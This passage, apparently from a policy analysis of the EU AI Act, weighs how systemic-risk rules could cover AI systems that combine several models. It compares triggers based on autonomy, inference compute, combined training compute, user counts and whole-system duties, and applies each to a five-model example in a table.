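Only a rule for whole systems would deal directly with capability that comes from combining models. The Commission has already accepted this idea for high-risk uses. In draft guidelines from 2026, it treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and assesses "split architectures" as a whole to prevent circumvention, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. It applies the same approach to agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A similar rule for systemic risk would need a different trigger, because a general-purpose system has no single purpose to judge it by.

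Osogami, the IBM researcher who called the compute thresholds arbitrary, would regulate agents by how autonomously they operate. This fits the worry about agents, since a system that works for two days without supervision can do more damage than one that stops after every step. But autonomy depends partly on how the product is set up and used. The same product could wait for a person's approval in one company and run freely in another, and an employee who approves everything adds little supervision. A regulator could address this by testing the most autonomous setting the product allows. It would still need a second measure, because some highly autonomous agents are harmless, such as one that sorts invoices all night.

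A limit on inference compute, the operations used per task, would cover systems that get their ability from long reasoning or many attempts. But it would also penalise inefficient systems. A dense model with 50 billion parameters takes about 10^11 operations per token, so five such models exchanging two million tokens on a task would use 2 × 10^17. A single model with 100 billion active parameters might finish in 300,000 tokens and use 6 × 10^16. The group would be closer to a legal limit even if it did the task worse. The seller also can't know in advance how much computation each customer will use.

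The simplest trigger would be the total training compute of all the models in the system. The Commission already adds up compute this way when a developer builds existing models into a mixture-of-experts model. A company could calculate the total before release, and splitting one large model into several smaller ones would no longer help it avoid the threshold.

Total training compute can be badly misleading, though. A website that lets users choose among twenty models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, would reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP although no two of the models ever work together, so the rule would have to count only models that share a task. The total can also be too low. The system that solved the million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle made over three million calls to one small model. Only that model's training compute would count, so the rule would have missed one of the most impressive results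 from organising models.

Builders might not be able to add up the training compute of the models they use either. Providers have to disclose this figure to the authorities but not to the companies that build on their models, as noted in the industry paper. Providers could instead give builders a range, such as 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, which would reveal less about their methods and would usually be enough to calculate the total.

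All of these triggers would affect many small companies, because thousands of businesses combine models and most of them could not carry out the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. A company that rents its models also can't protect their parameters against theft, because it never has them. A workable law would keep suppliers responsible for security and make the builder responsible for testing the combination and reporting incidents. It could also use combined compute as a filter, and require full testing only if the finished system scored at least as high as a reference model on general benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues designed their method for models, but their agent tests already give the model tools, so applying the method to a whole system would not be a large step.

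### The five models under each proposal

The table applies the proposals to the system with five specialist models, each trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Proposal | One company trains all five | Five suppliers and a separate builder | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 | Nobody assesses systemic risk | Nobody | Delegated act |
| Lower it below 4 × 10^24 | The company, model by model | Each supplier, for its own model | Delegated act |
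| Score each model's capability | The company, for any model that scores high enough alone | The supplier of any such model | Delegated act |
| Count users | The company, if the product is popular | The suppliers, if the product is popular | Designation now, new law for an automatic trigger |
| Regulate the developer | The company, if it is large enough | Probably nobody | New law |
| Regulate the system | The company | The builder | New law |

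Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would worsen the version of the example in which the planning model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, because its provider would no longer have to consider how the model might work with others. A later rule on combined compute would also fail to cover the five original models if it used 10^26, since they total only 2 × 10^25. That rule would need a separate threshold from the one for single models.

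Lowering the threshold would produce five assessments, one for each model. A company that trained all five could reasonably test them together, but five separate suppliers would each test only their own model and might all find nothing wrong. A capability score has the same limitation because it also rates each model separately. The planner might score high enough for the rule to apply if it is a good general model, but the others would probably score lower, and the system's strength lies in how the models work together.

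Counting users requires deciding whether indirect use counts. People who use the product interact with the planner, which calls the other models. If reach covers only direct interaction, the coding model might have no users, even if it did most of the work for millions of people.

**What the Commission can do alone.** By delegated act, the Commission can change the compute threshold and specify benchmarks, but both would still apply to a single model. It can also amend the criteria for designation in *Annex XIII*. These already allow it to consider the estimated cost of training, for instance, so a criterion on how a model performs together with others would fit. This would make it easier to designate the planner, but would impose no duties on a builder that isn't the provider of a model.

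Revising the guidelines would be even quicker. The Commission could state that specialist versions from the same pre-training run count as one model, which would settle the unclear case of a company that trains five versions of one base model. It could also publish an example of how it would designate a model that uses other models as tools.

Placing duties on developers or on whole systems would require a new law, because it would change who has to comply, and a delegated act cannot do that. A duty to report user numbers would also require a new law. The 2026 amendments show that legislators are willing to reopen the Act, though those amendments mainly gave companies more time. A duty for companies to test the systems they build on their own models would be the easiest to add, because the AI Office already supervises both the models and the systems.
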